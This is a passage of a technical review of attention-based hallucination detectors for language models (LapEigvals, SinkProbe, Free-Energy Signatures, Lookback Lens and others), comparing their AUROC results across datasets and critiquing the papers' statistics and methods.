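The printed formula for step 5 runs from rank T down to rank T − k, which would give k + 1 values, but the text makes clear that k is the intended number. With k = 2, map P from the earlier example contributes 0.067 and 0, and the separated map contributes 0 and −0.1, so a model with only these two heads would have the vector (0.067, 0, 0, −0.1).

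For Llama-3.1-8B with k = 100, the vector has 32 × 32 × 100 = 102,400 entries. TriviaQA provides at most 6,386 training answers, so there are about 16 entries per answer. Principal component analysis reduces each vector to its coordinates along the 512 directions in which the training vectors vary most. Because it does not use the labels, it can discard a direction in which the vectors vary little but which separates right answers from wrong ones. Anyone repeating the experiment should compute the directions from the training answers alone, to keep information from the test set out of the probe.

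The logistic regression uses the default settings of the scikit-learn library, apart from a limit of 2,000 iterations and balanced class weights. Balancing gives each answer the weight n / (2n_c), where n is the number of training answers and n_c the number in its class, so the two classes have equal total weight. It also shifts the predicted probabilities, and AUROC does not measure this shift. If 5% of the training answers are hallucinated, balancing multiplies the predicted odds of hallucination by about 19, so a prediction of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 5%.

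### Results on six datasets

Binkowski and colleagues generated answers to questions from six datasets at two temperatures, 0.1 and 1.0. A higher temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. They included CoQA and SQuADv2 to test the method on longer inputs. Hallucinations outnumbered correct answers in most datasets, but the two were roughly balanced in TriviaQA.

These are the test AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.0:

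| Dataset | Questions | AttentionScore | AttnLogDet | AttnEigvals | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CoQA** | 5,928 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.830 |
| **HaluEval** | 10,000 | 0.589 | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.874 |
| **NQ-Open** | 3,610 | 0.556 | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.827 |
| **SQuADv2** | 9,960 | 0.538 | 0.748 | 0.768 | 0.791 |
| **TriviaQA** | 7,983 | 0.532 | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.889 |
| **TruthfulQA** | 817 | 0.541 | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.829 |

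Most of the improvement over AttentionScore comes from training a probe, not from the Laplacian. On TriviaQA, AttnLogDet trains a probe on the same log-determinants that AttentionScore uses, head by head, and raises the AUROC from 0.532 to 0.842. Replacing the log-determinants with Laplacian eigenvalues adds another 0.047.

The lead of LapEigvals was usually smaller on the other two models:

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B, LapEigvals | Llama-3.2-3B, better of the other probes | Phi-3.5-mini, LapEigvals | Phi-3.5-mini, better of the other probes |
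|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CoQA** | 0.812 | 0.724 | 0.821 | 0.771 |
| **HaluEval** | 0.828 | 0.819 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| **NQ-Open** | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| **SQuADv2** | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.795 | 0.782 |
| **TriviaQA** | 0.832 | 0.804 | 0.872 | 0.850 |
| **TruthfulQA** | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.777 | 0.802 |

LapEigvals scored highest in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, and its average lead over the better of the other two probes was 0.022. The lead was largest on CoQA, at 0.048 to 0.088. The paper names TruthfulQA as the only exception, but AttnEigvals was also ahead by 0.001 on NQ-Open with Llama-3.2-3B, effectively a tie.

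TruthfulQA is too small to rank the probes. Its test set has at most 163 answers, so an AUROC near 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.03. LapEigvals trailed by 0.004 to 0.025, which is within that error. On TriviaQA, where the test set has up to 1,597 answers, the standard error is about 0.008, so LapEigvals's lead of 0.046 with Llama-3.1-8B is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The small size of TruthfulQA also makes overfitting more likely. At most 653 answers are used for training, and a linear classifier with 512 inputs can almost always separate that many points perfectly, even if their labels are random. Logistic regression in scikit-learn penalises large weights, which reduces overfitting but does not prevent it. With Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.1, AttnEigvals had an AUROC of 0.979 on the training answers and 0.819 on the test answers. For LapEigvals, AUROC fell from 0.903 to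 0.822. This smaller drop supports Binkowski and colleagues' view that the Laplacian features are more robust, although both probes performed about equally well on new answers.

### Tests on individual heads

Before training any probe, Binkowski and colleagues checked whether single attention heads behave differently on right and wrong answers. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the ten largest Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly (p < 0.05) in 91% of heads, compared with 80% for the log-determinant. The percentage was higher for the eigenvalues in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. The gap was widest for Llama-3.1-8B on CoQA, at 87% against 40%.

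A head can show a statistically significant difference between right and wrong answers and still be almost useless by itself for detection. The Mann–Whitney statistic divided by the number of pairs is the AUROC, so the test's significance threshold corresponds to a particular AUROC. With about 8,000 answers split evenly between right and wrong, an AUROC of 0.513 is enough for p < 0.05.

The comparison between the two kinds of feature is also uneven. Each of a head's ten eigenvalues counted as a separate example, which multiplied the sample size by ten and lowered the required AUROC to about 0.504. The log-determinant had only one value per answer, so it needed a higher AUROC. The test also assumes that examples are independent, but ten eigenvalues from one answer are not. The probe results are better evidence for the Laplacian because they measure prediction on answers outside the training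 set.

### Varying the number of eigenvalues and layers

On TriviaQA, probes generally improved as k increased, but LapEigvals was less sensitive to k than AttnEigvals. LapEigvals with only 5 eigenvalues per head outperformed AttnEigvals with 100, so its advantage does not come from having more inputs.

Across the three models, six datasets and two temperatures, Binkowski and colleagues obtained the best LapEigvals result at k = 100 in 29 of 36 cases. This was the largest value they tried, so a larger k might have worked better. On CoQA, however, the best k was 10 or 25 in five of six cases.

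For short questions, k = 100 probably keeps most of the spectrum. Some of the shorter prompts produced texts of fewer than 100 tokens, and the main prompt exceeds that length largely because it includes solved examples. The hundredth-largest eigenvalue ranks near the bottom in a text of 120 tokens but near the top in one of 1,000. At a fixed k, the lower-ranked features therefore also reflect the length of the text.

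The probe worked much better with all layers than with one. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA at temperature 0.1, the best single layer reached 0.780 and all layers together reached 0.872. A single layer has 3,200 features at k = 100. Principal component analysis reduces these to 512, as it does for all layers together, so the two probes fit the same number of weights. The single layer also had an advantage, because it was chosen for its performance. The best layer varied by dataset at temperature 1.0. Counting from 0, it was layer 14 on HaluEval and layer 31, the last, on NQ-Open.

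### Varying the temperature and prompt

To test the effect of temperature while keeping the classes balanced, Binkowski and colleagues drew 1,000 hallucinated and 1,000 correct TriviaQA answers at each temperature. They repeated the draw ten times and trained new probes on each sample. All the probes improved as the temperature rose, and LapEigvals performed best at every temperature.

They suggest that hallucinations may have different characteristics at high temperatures, and also point to properties of softmax. The first explanation is more direct, because the sampling temperature acts on the model's next-token prediction and leaves the attention softmax unchanged, so it can affect the attention maps only by changing the text. At temperature 1.0, some wrong answers may come from sampling an unlikely token, and these errors may be easier to detect than false answers to which the model assigns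 high probability.

Probes did better on answers generated at a higher temperature for balanced TriviaQA samples, but not for every dataset. For LapEigvals with Llama-3.2-3B, AUROC fell from 0.779 at temperature 0.1 to 0.693 at 1.0 on NQ-Open, and from 0.857 to 0.828 on HaluEval. These results are exceptions to the claim in the paper's appendix that probes consistently do better at temperature 1.0.

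In the test of prompts, the authors generated TriviaQA answers with four different prompts and kept 50 eigenvalues per head:

| Prompt | AttnLogDet | AttnEigvals | LapEigvals | Lead of LapEigvals over the better of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One solved example** | 0.847 | 0.840 | 0.882 | 0.035 |
| **No examples, medium length** | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.890 | 0.020 |
| **Five solved examples (main prompt)** | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.888 | 0.046 |
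| **No examples, short** | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.895 | 0.020 |

LapEigvals performed best with every prompt and varied the least. The standard deviations calculated from the table are 0.005 for LapEigvals, 0.008 for AttnLogDet and 0.018 for AttnEigvals, which supports the paper's conclusion. The paper reports 0.05, 0.016 and 0.07, which would contradict that conclusion by making AttnLogDet the most stable, so the reported deviations are probably errors.

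Of the four prompts, the five-example prompt used for all the main results produced the largest lead. The lead was less than half as large with either prompt that had no solved examples, so the main results may overstate how much the Laplacian adds with other prompts.

### Choosing k and estimating the error

Binkowski and colleagues tried five values of k and reported the result with the highest AUROC. They describe a training set and a test set but no validation set, so they appear to have chosen k using the same test answers they used to compute the final score. That would make the reported scores somewhat too high.

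If the five results varied independently around the same true value, the best would exceed it by 1.16 standard errors on average, or roughly 0.01 on TriviaQA and 0.04 on TruthfulQA. Choosing the best k should inflate the score by less than this, because the five probes share their answers and many of their features. AttnEigvals had the same advantage, but AttnLogDet has no k to choose. Selection could explain some of the narrow leads in the main results, but not the 0.046 lead on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B.

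The main results also come from a single split of the data, with one training run each and no error bars. Logistic regression gives almost the same result whenever it is trained on the same data, but a different split would change the scores. In their 2026 paper on attention sinks, Binkowski and colleagues retrained LapEigvals with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the answers serves once as the test set.

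A new user could avoid the selection bias by using cross-validation within the training set to choose k and, if the probe uses only one layer, that layer.

### Practical limits

A judge model can cheaply supply labels for training a LapEigvals probe, but Binkowski and colleagues warn that its mistakes add noise. The probe also learns to flag whatever the judge labels as errors, so if the judge rejects correct answers that are worded unusually, the probe may learn to flag unusual wording.

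The prompt and answer together must have at least k tokens, because each token has one eigenvalue. A probe trained with k = 100 cannot score a text of 80 tokens without some rule for filling the missing entries. Adding zeros would be a poor choice, because zero is also the eigenvalue of the last token and lies in the middle of the possible range. Solved examples in the prompt lengthen the text, but they also change the attention maps. A smaller k avoids the problem but somewhat reduces accuracy.

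A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B cannot score answers from Llama-3.2-3B, because the smaller model's 28 layers of 24 heads give only 67,200 entries at k = 100, fewer than the probe takes as input. Even if two models have the same number of layers and heads, head 5 in one may not have the same function as head 5 in the other. Each new model therefore needs its own probe, trained on labelled answers from that model.

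### Free-Energy Signatures

*Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (Khazem, 2026) summarises the whole spectrum in a fixed number of features instead of keeping only the k largest eigenvalues. Its method, Free-Energy Signatures, averages all the heads in a layer into one graph, as Noël's scores do, and takes the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_T of that graph's symmetrised Laplacian.

The central quantity comes from statistical physics, where it describes how a system spreads over its energy levels. It is the partition function

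Z(β) = Σ exp(−βλ_k)

where β is a positive number that the researcher chooses. An eigenvalue much smaller than 1/β adds almost 1 to the sum, and one much larger adds almost nothing. Z(β) is therefore a soft count of the eigenvalues below about 1/β. The line of four nodes from the first section gives these values:

| Middle weight | Eigenvalues | Z at β = 0.01 | Z at β = 1 | Z at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
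| **1** | 0, 0.586, 2, 3.414 | 3.94 | 1.72 | 1.003 |
| **0.1** | 0, 0.095, 2, 2.105 | 3.96 | 2.17 | 1.39 |
| **0** | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 3.96 | 2.27 | 2.00 |

At β = 0.01, all four eigenvalues contribute almost fully to Z, so Z is nearly the same for each graph. At β = 10, only eigenvalues close to zero contribute much, so Z rises from 1 to 2 as the line splits into two parts.

Khazem computes four functions of the spectrum:

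| Function | Formula |
|---|---|
| **Free energy** | F(β) = −(1/β) log Z(β) |
| **Entropy** | S(β) = −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k = exp(−βλ_k) / Z(β) |
| **Heat capacity** | C(β) = β² × the variance of the eigenvalues when λ_k has probability p_k |
| **Spectral form factor** | g(t) = \|Σ exp(−itμ_k)\|² / T² |

In the last formula, i is the imaginary unit and the μ_k are the eigenvalues, rescaled so that neighbouring ones are about 1 apart on average. The form factor depends on how regularly the eigenvalues are spaced. The method evaluates the first three functions at 20 values of β between 0.01 and 100, and g at 30 values of t, which gives 90 features per layer and 2,880 for a model with 32 layers.

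These features go into a logistic regression, so the main detector is a trained probe. The paper calls the features themselves training-free because computing them requires no labels or changes to the language model. Unlike LapEigvals, the method produces the same number of features regardless of text length. However, Khazem warns that the spacing statistics become noisy in answers shorter than about 16 tokens.

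Some of the features are simpler than their names suggest. When β is small, the free energy is approximately

F(β) ≈ −(log T)/β + (mean eigenvalue)

The diagonal of a layer's symmetrised Laplacian adds up to T minus the total self-attention, so the mean eigenvalue is 1 minus the average self-attention. At β = 0.01, doubling the length of the text lowers the first term, −(log T)/β, by 100 × log 2, or about 69, while the second term, the mean eigenvalue, can only vary between 0 and 1. The feature is therefore almost purely a measure of length. At small β the entropy is close to log T, so it also measures length. Khazem does not control for length, so part of the probe's accuracy could come from differences in length between right and wrong answers.

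### What the whole spectrum adds

Khazem tested the method on six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the datasets contain questions with short reference answers or known misconceptions (TriviaQA, NQ-Open, TruthfulQA and HaluEval), and two contain mathematical problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). The HaluEval labels come from the dataset's own annotations. For the other question-answering datasets, an answer counts as correct if it contains the text of a reference answer. This rule can reject a correct paraphrase, especially on TruthfulQA, where the references are often whole sentences. For the mathematical problems, a program compares the final number with the reference.

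The mean AUROCs over all 36 combinations were:

| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| **Probe on Free-Energy Signatures** | 0.763 |
| **Probe on four graph statistics adapted from Noël** | 0.739 |
| **Probe on the ten largest eigenvalues per layer** | 0.698 |
| **Perplexity, reversed** | 0.639 |

The new features gained 0.065 over a probe on the ten largest eigenvalues. Khazem calls this probe LapEigvals, but it is a different method. It takes ten eigenvalues from the symmetrised Laplacian of each layer's head-averaged graph, or 320 inputs for a 32-layer model. LapEigvals at k = 100 takes 102,400 inputs from separate heads and does not symmetrise the Laplacian, although Khazem says it does. The gain therefore does not show that the new features outperform LapEigvals.

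Even as a comparison on the symmetrised Laplacian, the result has a likely explanation that doesn't involve physics. The largest eigenvalues of this matrix mostly reflect the tokens with the highest degrees, such as attention sinks. The new features also include the small eigenvalues, which depend on how groups of tokens connect. Using 50 large eigenvalues instead of 10 raised the baseline's score on HaluEval only from 0.698 to 0.705. A fairer baseline would have included eigenvalues from both ends of the spectrum and the text's length.

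The lead over Noël's statistics is smaller, at 0.024, and the description of that baseline contains an error. Khazem describes projecting the final token's hidden state onto the Laplacian's eigenvectors. An eigenvector has one entry per token, so this projection is undefined unless the number of tokens happens to equal the dimension of the hidden state. Noël's method uses the hidden states of all the tokens. The code must have computed something other than what Khazem describes, so readers cannot reproduce the published comparison from the description.

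The paper also reports two different averages for its own probe. The average is 0.763 across the 36 combinations in the main results, but 0.798 across 36 combinations in the ablations, with the same features. This difference of 0.035 is larger than the reported lead over Noël's statistics. In the ablations, removing the form factor lowered the average to 0.762, and removing the free energy lowered it to 0.770. Keeping the heads separate raised it slightly, to 0.804. These comparisons may still indicate which features matter, but the absolute scores are uncertain.

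Results on transfer between models raise a further doubt. Khazem trained a probe on Llama-3-8B and applied it unchanged to five other models, where its mean AUROC was about 0.83. On MATH-500 it reached 0.840, whereas probes trained and tested on the same model averaged 0.683. A probe would not normally work so much better on models it was not trained on. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so their feature vectors also differ in length from that of Llama-3-8B, and the paper does not explain how one probe could take them all as input.

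Khazem also proposes a score that needs no trained classifier, based on random matrix theory. In large random symmetric matrices, neighbouring eigenvalues tend not to be close together, while independently placed eigenvalues often are. Dividing the smaller of two neighbouring gaps by the larger measures this difference. The average ratio is about 0.536 for the random matrices and 0.386 for independent eigenvalues. On HaluEval, the average ratio across the six models was 0.52 for correct answers and 0.41 for hallucinated ones.

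The score measures how far a text's form factor lies from the average curve for random matrices of the same size, and it reached a mean AUROC of 0.71. Hallucinated answers were further from the curve on the four question-answering datasets, but correct answers were further from it on the two mathematical ones, so, as with conductance, a user needs some labelled answers to know which direction indicates a hallucination. The paper also proves a lower bound on this score's AUROC, but with the measured differences between right and wrong answers, the bound is at most 0.31. A random score achieves 0.5, so the theorem does not show that the score works.

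## Comparison with simpler attention features

Each eigenvalue in LapEigvals is the average attention that a token receives minus the attention it gives itself. Both quantities are available directly from the attention map, so researchers can train a probe on each one and check whether their difference predicts hallucinations better than either alone. AttnEigvals already uses only the attention tokens give themselves, and SinkProbe uses only the attention they receive.

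### Self-attention, received attention and their difference

In their 2026 paper on attention sinks, Binkowski and colleagues tested these probes on seven datasets and four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Six of the datasets also appear in the EMNLP version of the LapEigvals paper, including GSM8K, which contains math word problems. The seventh, UMWP, tests how models handle word problems that have no answer. The models generated answers at temperature 0.1. GPT-4.1 labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference, except on GSM8K, where a program checked the result.

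Binkowski and colleagues discarded answers that were longer than 2,048 tokens or that the judge could not verify. On HaluEval this removed about 25% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers but only 0.3% of Mistral-Nemo's, so results for different models do not cover the same questions. But within one model, every probe used the same answers and the same five folds. All probes were class-balanced logistic regressions, this time without principal component analysis.

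Averaging the published scores over the 28 combinations of model and dataset gives:

| Probe | Input from each head | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| **AttnEigvals** | largest self-attention weights | 0.786 |
| **AttnLogDet** | sum of the logarithms of all self-attention weights | 0.794 |
| **LapEigvals** | largest values of received attention minus self-attention | 0.805 |
| **SinkProbe** | largest values of received attention | 0.824 |

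Received attention predicts hallucinations better than self-attention does, and subtracting self-attention from it makes the probe slightly worse. LapEigvals beat both self-attention probes in 21 of the 28 combinations, so it does gain something from received attention.

Self-attention is still informative in some cases. On UMWP with Llama-3.2-3B, AttnLogDet scored 0.809, compared with 0.757 for SinkProbe and 0.720 for LapEigvals. AttnEigvals, which uses the same diagonal but keeps only its largest entries, scored 0.704. The useful signal there probably comes from tokens with very little self-attention, because small weights dominate the logarithm.

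This comparison is not a perfectly clean ablation, because a sink score includes some self-attention. If m_i is again the average attention that token i receives from later tokens, and n_i the number of tokens that can attend to it,

s_i = a_ii / n_i + (1 − 1/n_i) m_i

Self-attention has negligible weight in the sink score of a token near the start of a long text, half the weight for the second-to-last token, and all of it for the last token. SinkProbe can therefore use self-attention at the end of an answer, where the LapEigvals eigenvalues shrink towards zero. Training a third probe on m_i alone would be a cleaner test.

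Sorting also complicates the comparison, because subtracting self-attention changes the order of the tokens, so the two probes may keep different tokens from the same head. A probe that received s_i and a_ii for the same tokens could learn whether to subtract one from the other.

### SinkProbe and LapEigvals on each dataset

In each cell below, the first number is the AUROC of LapEigvals and the second that of SinkProbe:

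| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | 0.825, 0.845 | 0.775, 0.854 | 0.826, 0.824 | 0.804, 0.811 |
| **HaluEval** | 0.837, 0.847 | 0.822, 0.846 | 0.878, 0.890 | 0.831, 0.849 |
| **NQ-Open** | 0.736, 0.758 | 0.820, 0.821 | 0.787, 0.789 | 0.765, 0.787 |
| **SQuADv2** | 0.753, 0.769 | 0.767, 0.764 | 0.785, 0.798 | 0.777, 0.790 |
| **TriviaQA** | 0.824, 0.835 | 0.859, 0.877 | 0.874, 0.883 | 0.860, 0.878 |
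| **TruthfulQA** | 0.748, 0.785 | 0.755, 0.761 | 0.757, 0.778 | 0.806, 0.821 |
| **UMWP** | 0.720, 0.757 | 0.862, 0.896 | 0.834, 0.879 | 0.847, 0.876 |

The SinkProbe score for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA is calculated from its stated lead of 1.0% over the next-best detector. SinkProbe ranked first among the paper's seven detectors in 23 of the 28 combinations. It beat LapEigvals in 26, and its average lead over LapEigvals across all 28 was 0.019.

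Many of these leads are small compared with the variation between folds. The gap exceeds the larger of the two probes' standard deviations in only 13 of the 28 cells. On GSM8K with Phi-3.5-mini, SinkProbe led by 0.079, but the standard deviation for LapEigvals was 0.047. The dataset has only 138 hallucinated answers from that model, or about 28 per fold.

These standard deviations probably overstate the uncertainty about the gap, because some folds are harder than others for every probe, and this shared difficulty cancels when two probes are compared on the same fold. The paper does not report fold-by-fold differences, so readers cannot calculate the uncertainty directly. The consistency across cells is better evidence. SinkProbe's average lead is positive on all seven datasets, ranging from 0.010 on SQuADv2 to 0.036 on UMWP, the only dataset where the gap exceeds both standard deviations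 for every model.

For SinkProbe, LapEigvals and AttnEigvals, the paper reports the best of nine values of k between 1 and 100, apparently chosen on the same folds that produce the final score. Choosing k this way gives these methods a small advantage over AttnLogDet, which has no k, but it does not obviously favour SinkProbe over LapEigvals. The best k was 100 for LapEigvals in 21 of 28 cases and for SinkProbe in 14. Both probes came close to their best scores with fewer than ten values per head.

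### The tokens behind SinkProbe's features

To find out which sink scores matter, Binkowski and colleagues trained another logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which charges the probe for the absolute size of its weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. They used ten sink scores per head, two models and four datasets:

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B, kept of 6,720 | Mistral-Nemo, kept of 12,800 |
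|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | 38 | 82 |
| **NQ-Open** | 204 | 510 |
| **TruthfulQA** | 58 | 110 |
| **UMWP** | 228 | 177 |

The probe kept between 1% and 4% of the features, and those in the middle and final layers had the most weight. The other heads may still carry signal, because an L1 penalty tends to keep one of several strongly correlated features and drop the rest. SHAP, another measure of feature importance, spread importance over more features, although its top features largely overlapped with those of the sparse probe.

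The number of features kept also depends on the amount of data. Scikit-learn sums the errors over all training answers before adding the penalty, so the same penalty setting has less influence on a larger dataset. The probe kept the fewest features on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the two smallest datasets.

The second-ranked token in a head, like the first, is usually in the prompt. From the third rank on, the tokens come increasingly from the answer, especially on GSM8K. Part of this shift may occur because GSM8K's long worked solutions supply more answer tokens. Tokens near the end can also rank highly because few others can attend to them, so their self-attention counts for more. The most frequent top-ranked tokens were special markers, spaces, punctuation and answer-format markers. This fits the definition of an attention sink better than it fits an explanation based on key facts in the question.

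Binkowski and colleagues also argue that the probe relies mainly on sinks with large value vectors, which they call computationally active. When two tokens receive equal attention, the one with the larger value vector changes the head's output more. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and NQ-Open, they compared the size of head outputs between hallucinated and correct answers. The differences peaked in the same middle layers as the probe's weights.

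This is weak evidence about individual sinks. Two layer profiles can peak together for many reasons, and a large output can come from tokens other than the sink. A sink also doesn't need a large value vector to be a useful feature. The start marker's value vector is typically small, but attention to the marker leaves less for other tokens, so its sink score can still show how much of the remaining text a head uses. The paper describes the association as correlational and notes that it fails in some layers.

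### The rise in AttentionScore

The AttentionScore baseline has a higher AUROC in the 2026 paper than in the LapEigvals paper. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.532 to 0.678. On HaluEval, NQ-Open, SQuADv2 and TruthfulQA, it rose by 0.12 to 0.18, and on GSM8K by much less. The 2026 paper does not discuss the change.

Some explanations for the rise from 0.532 to 0.678 can be ruled out or look unlikely. Reversing the score would turn 0.532 into only 0.468. Chance is not a plausible cause, because the standard deviation across folds on TriviaQA is 0.011. The earlier figures come from temperature 1.0 and the later ones from 0.1, but the lower temperature is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the trained probes did worse at lower temperatures on balanced TriviaQA samples. The 2026 paper describes the score as an aggregate over all layers and heads, so the improvement probably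 does not come from using labels to pick the best layer.

The trained probes' scores hardly changed. AttnLogDet, which starts from the same logarithms, went from 0.842 to 0.827 on TriviaQA. LapEigvals went from 0.872 at temperature 0.1 to 0.874 in the new paper. The attention maps therefore seem to contain about as much information as before, and the change is in how well a plain average ranks the answers.

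The prompt could have this effect. The main prompt in the LapEigvals paper opens with the same instructions and five solved examples for every question. Later tokens cannot affect earlier rows of a causal map, so those opening tokens have identical self-attention weights for every answer. If their logarithms add up to C and those of the remaining tokens to v, the average is

(C + v) / T

Suppose the opening has 400 tokens with a mean logarithm of −3, and the question and answer have a mean of −4. With 20 tokens in the question and answer the score is −3.05, and with 60 it is −3.13, a change due only to length. A trained probe can partly correct for this by weighing heads against one another, which a single average cannot do. The 2026 paper used a different question-answering prompt, judge and filter. Nobody has tested these changes separately, so the prompt's effect remains a hypothesis.

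### Lookback Lens and topological divergence

Two other detectors in the comparison use the boundary between the prompt and the answer, which LapEigvals ignores. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, proposed that a model is more likely to hallucinate when it attends to its own words instead of the supplied context. For each answer token and head, their method computes the average attention per prompt token, P, and the average attention per earlier answer token, R. The lookback ratio is

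P / (P + R)

Binkowski and colleagues print the ratio with R in the numerator, which gives 1 minus the original ratio. This makes no difference to a logistic regression, because fitting can reverse the sign of the weight.

They also write that sink scores and lookback ratios are not algebraically related. This is true of a single token's ratio, but the totals are related. Prompt tokens attend only to the prompt, so their column totals add up to the number of prompt tokens plus the answer's total attention to the prompt. If the first two tokens of map P form the prompt, their columns total 2.6 + 0.8 = 3.4. Subtracting the 2 prompt tokens leaves 1.4, which is the attention to the prompt from token 3 (0.8) and token 4 (0.6). SinkProbe loses this connection when it sorts the scores and discards their positions.

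Topological divergence, which Bazarova and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how closely the answer is tied to the prompt. It treats 1 − a_ij as the distance between tokens i and j and merges the prompt into a single node. It then finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. The score is the tree's total length.

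This score distinguishes maps P and Q, even though they have the same Laplacian eigenvalues and sink scores. If tokens 1 and 2 are the prompt, the shortest links in P have lengths 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for token 3 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for token 4, for a total of 0.8. In Q both lengths are 0.5, for a total of 1.0. Lookback Lens cannot distinguish the two maps, because in both, 0.8 of token 3's attention and 0.6 of token 4's go to the prompt.

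Lookback Lens and topological divergence both have a mean AUROC of 0.812 when used as inputs to the same logistic regression, slightly above LapEigvals at 0.805. Lookback Lens did better than LapEigvals in 17 of the 28 combinations, and topological divergence did better in 20. Each tied with LapEigvals in one. Both methods need only one kind of summary per head, whereas LapEigvals usually did best with 100 eigenvalues per head.

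SinkProbe, at 0.824, did better on average than Lookback Lens and topological divergence, even though it ignores the prompt boundary and which tokens attend to which. Most of these datasets test knowledge and supply no document, so the prompt consists mainly of instructions and a question. Lookback Lens and topological divergence were designed for answers based on a supplied text, so this comparison provides little evidence about how well they work for such answers.

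### Token Difference eigenvalues in a probe

Viganò and colleagues tried the eigenvalues of their Token Difference Operator as probe inputs. These depend on how differently tokens distribute their attention, which the directed Laplacian's eigenvalues do not record. They followed the LapEigvals procedure with Llama-3.1-8B and used a DeepSeek model as the judge:

| Dataset | AttnEigvals | AttnLogDet | LapEigvals | Token Difference eigenvalues |
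|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CoQA** | 0.800 | 0.778 | 0.852 | 0.824 |
| **GSM8K** | 0.860 | 0.859 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| **TriviaQA** | 0.839 | 0.835 | 0.892 | 0.873 |
| **TruthfulQA** | 0.800 | 0.836 | 0.810 | 0.845 |

LapEigvals scored higher than the Token Difference eigenvalues by 0.028 on CoQA and 0.019 on TriviaQA, but lower by 0.035 on TruthfulQA. The two tied on GSM8K. The paper reports no measure of spread for these figures. TruthfulQA is again too small to show which method is better, and AttnLogDet did nearly as well there as the Token Difference eigenvalues.

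The comparison also limits the Token Difference probe to 16 eigenvalues per head. The first is always 1, so unless the authors removed it, only 15 can vary. The authors suggest that the leading eigenvalues often match or outperform the Laplacian features when both probes use few values, but they did not publish results for different numbers of values.

Comparing the Token Difference eigenvalues with LapEigvals is the closest thing to a direct test of the bottleneck conjecture with a trained probe. The second Token Difference eigenvalue is close to 1 when the query-key graph has a severe bottleneck, whereas LapEigvals cannot detect bottlenecks. If bottlenecks were the main signal, the Token Difference eigenvalues should have clearly outperformed LapEigvals, but LapEigvals did better on two of the four datasets.

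The Token Difference Operator did better in a score without a trained classifier. Viganò and colleagues took an existing method, RAUQ, which updates a confidence value at every answer token:

c_t = α p_t + (1 − α) g_t c_{t−1}

Here p_t is the probability the model gave the token, g_t is a signal from the attention map, and α is 0.2. They replaced only g_t in the formula. The results below are prediction rejection ratios for Llama-3.1-8B. A ratio of 1 means that discarding the least confident answers first removes the worst answers first, and 0 means that this order is no better than random.

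| Attention signal | Question answering, mean | Summarisation, mean |
|---|---|---|
| **Directed Laplacian** | 0.328 | 0.410 |
| **Log-determinant** | 0.328 | 0.417 |
| **Attention to the previous token** (original RAUQ) | 0.368 | 0.414 |
| **Participation ratio of the Token Difference Operator** | 0.383 | 0.507 |

As a single signal, the Laplacian did no better than the log-determinant, and on questions it did worse than attention to the previous token. The Token Difference signal had an advantage with Llama, but with Qwen2.5-7B it scored below the original RAUQ on questions (0.372 against 0.394). The Llama result suggests that the pairing of tokens carries some information about quality, especially in summaries, although the trained probe on short answers gained little from it.

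### Curvature, message passing and frequency

Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, looked for bottlenecks with a different measure, Forman–Ricci curvature. The curvature of a link is the sum of the total weights of the two tokens it joins, minus a penalty for the other links attached to those tokens. They interpret a strongly negative value as a sign that information has to pass through that link. On NQ-Open, most heads in the last five layers of Llama-3.1-8B had lower mean curvature on hallucinated answers. Mistral-7B had a similar pattern, but in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B it appeared only in the last layer.

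Another of the paper's results fits poorly with the bottleneck interpretation. In Llama and Mistral, hallucinated answers also had more widely spread attention, as measured by entropy. According to the paper, spreading attention evenly reduces the curvature penalty, so these answers should have had higher curvature, but their curvature was lower. A difference in length could produce both results. If a token attends equally to n others, its penalty grows at least in proportion to n, and the highest possible entropy grows as log n. Longer texts would then tend to have lower curvature and higher entropy, whatever their content.

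Curvature is expensive to compute, so the detector itself uses simpler features. One is "outgoingness", the sum of two linked tokens' out-degrees. Attention rows sum to 1, so if a token's link to itself does not count, its out-degree is 1 − a_ii and the outgoingness of a link is

2 − a_ii − a_jj

On this reading, outgoingness is self-attention with its sign reversed. The best version of the detector uses five numbers from each head: three percentiles of outgoingness, the entropy and the mean self-attention. Jalilifard and colleagues report that outgoingness and entropy gave a substantially higher AUROC than LapEigvals on TruthfulQA and NQ-Open, in nearly the same set-up but with labels from GPT-4. This result would then be another case in which plain attention statistics outperform the Laplacian, but it would not support the bottleneck conjecture.

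Hallucinated answers had higher self-attention in most heads of Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, but lower self-attention in most heads of Llama and Mistral. A probe can learn either pattern, but excess self-attention cannot explain hallucination in all four models.

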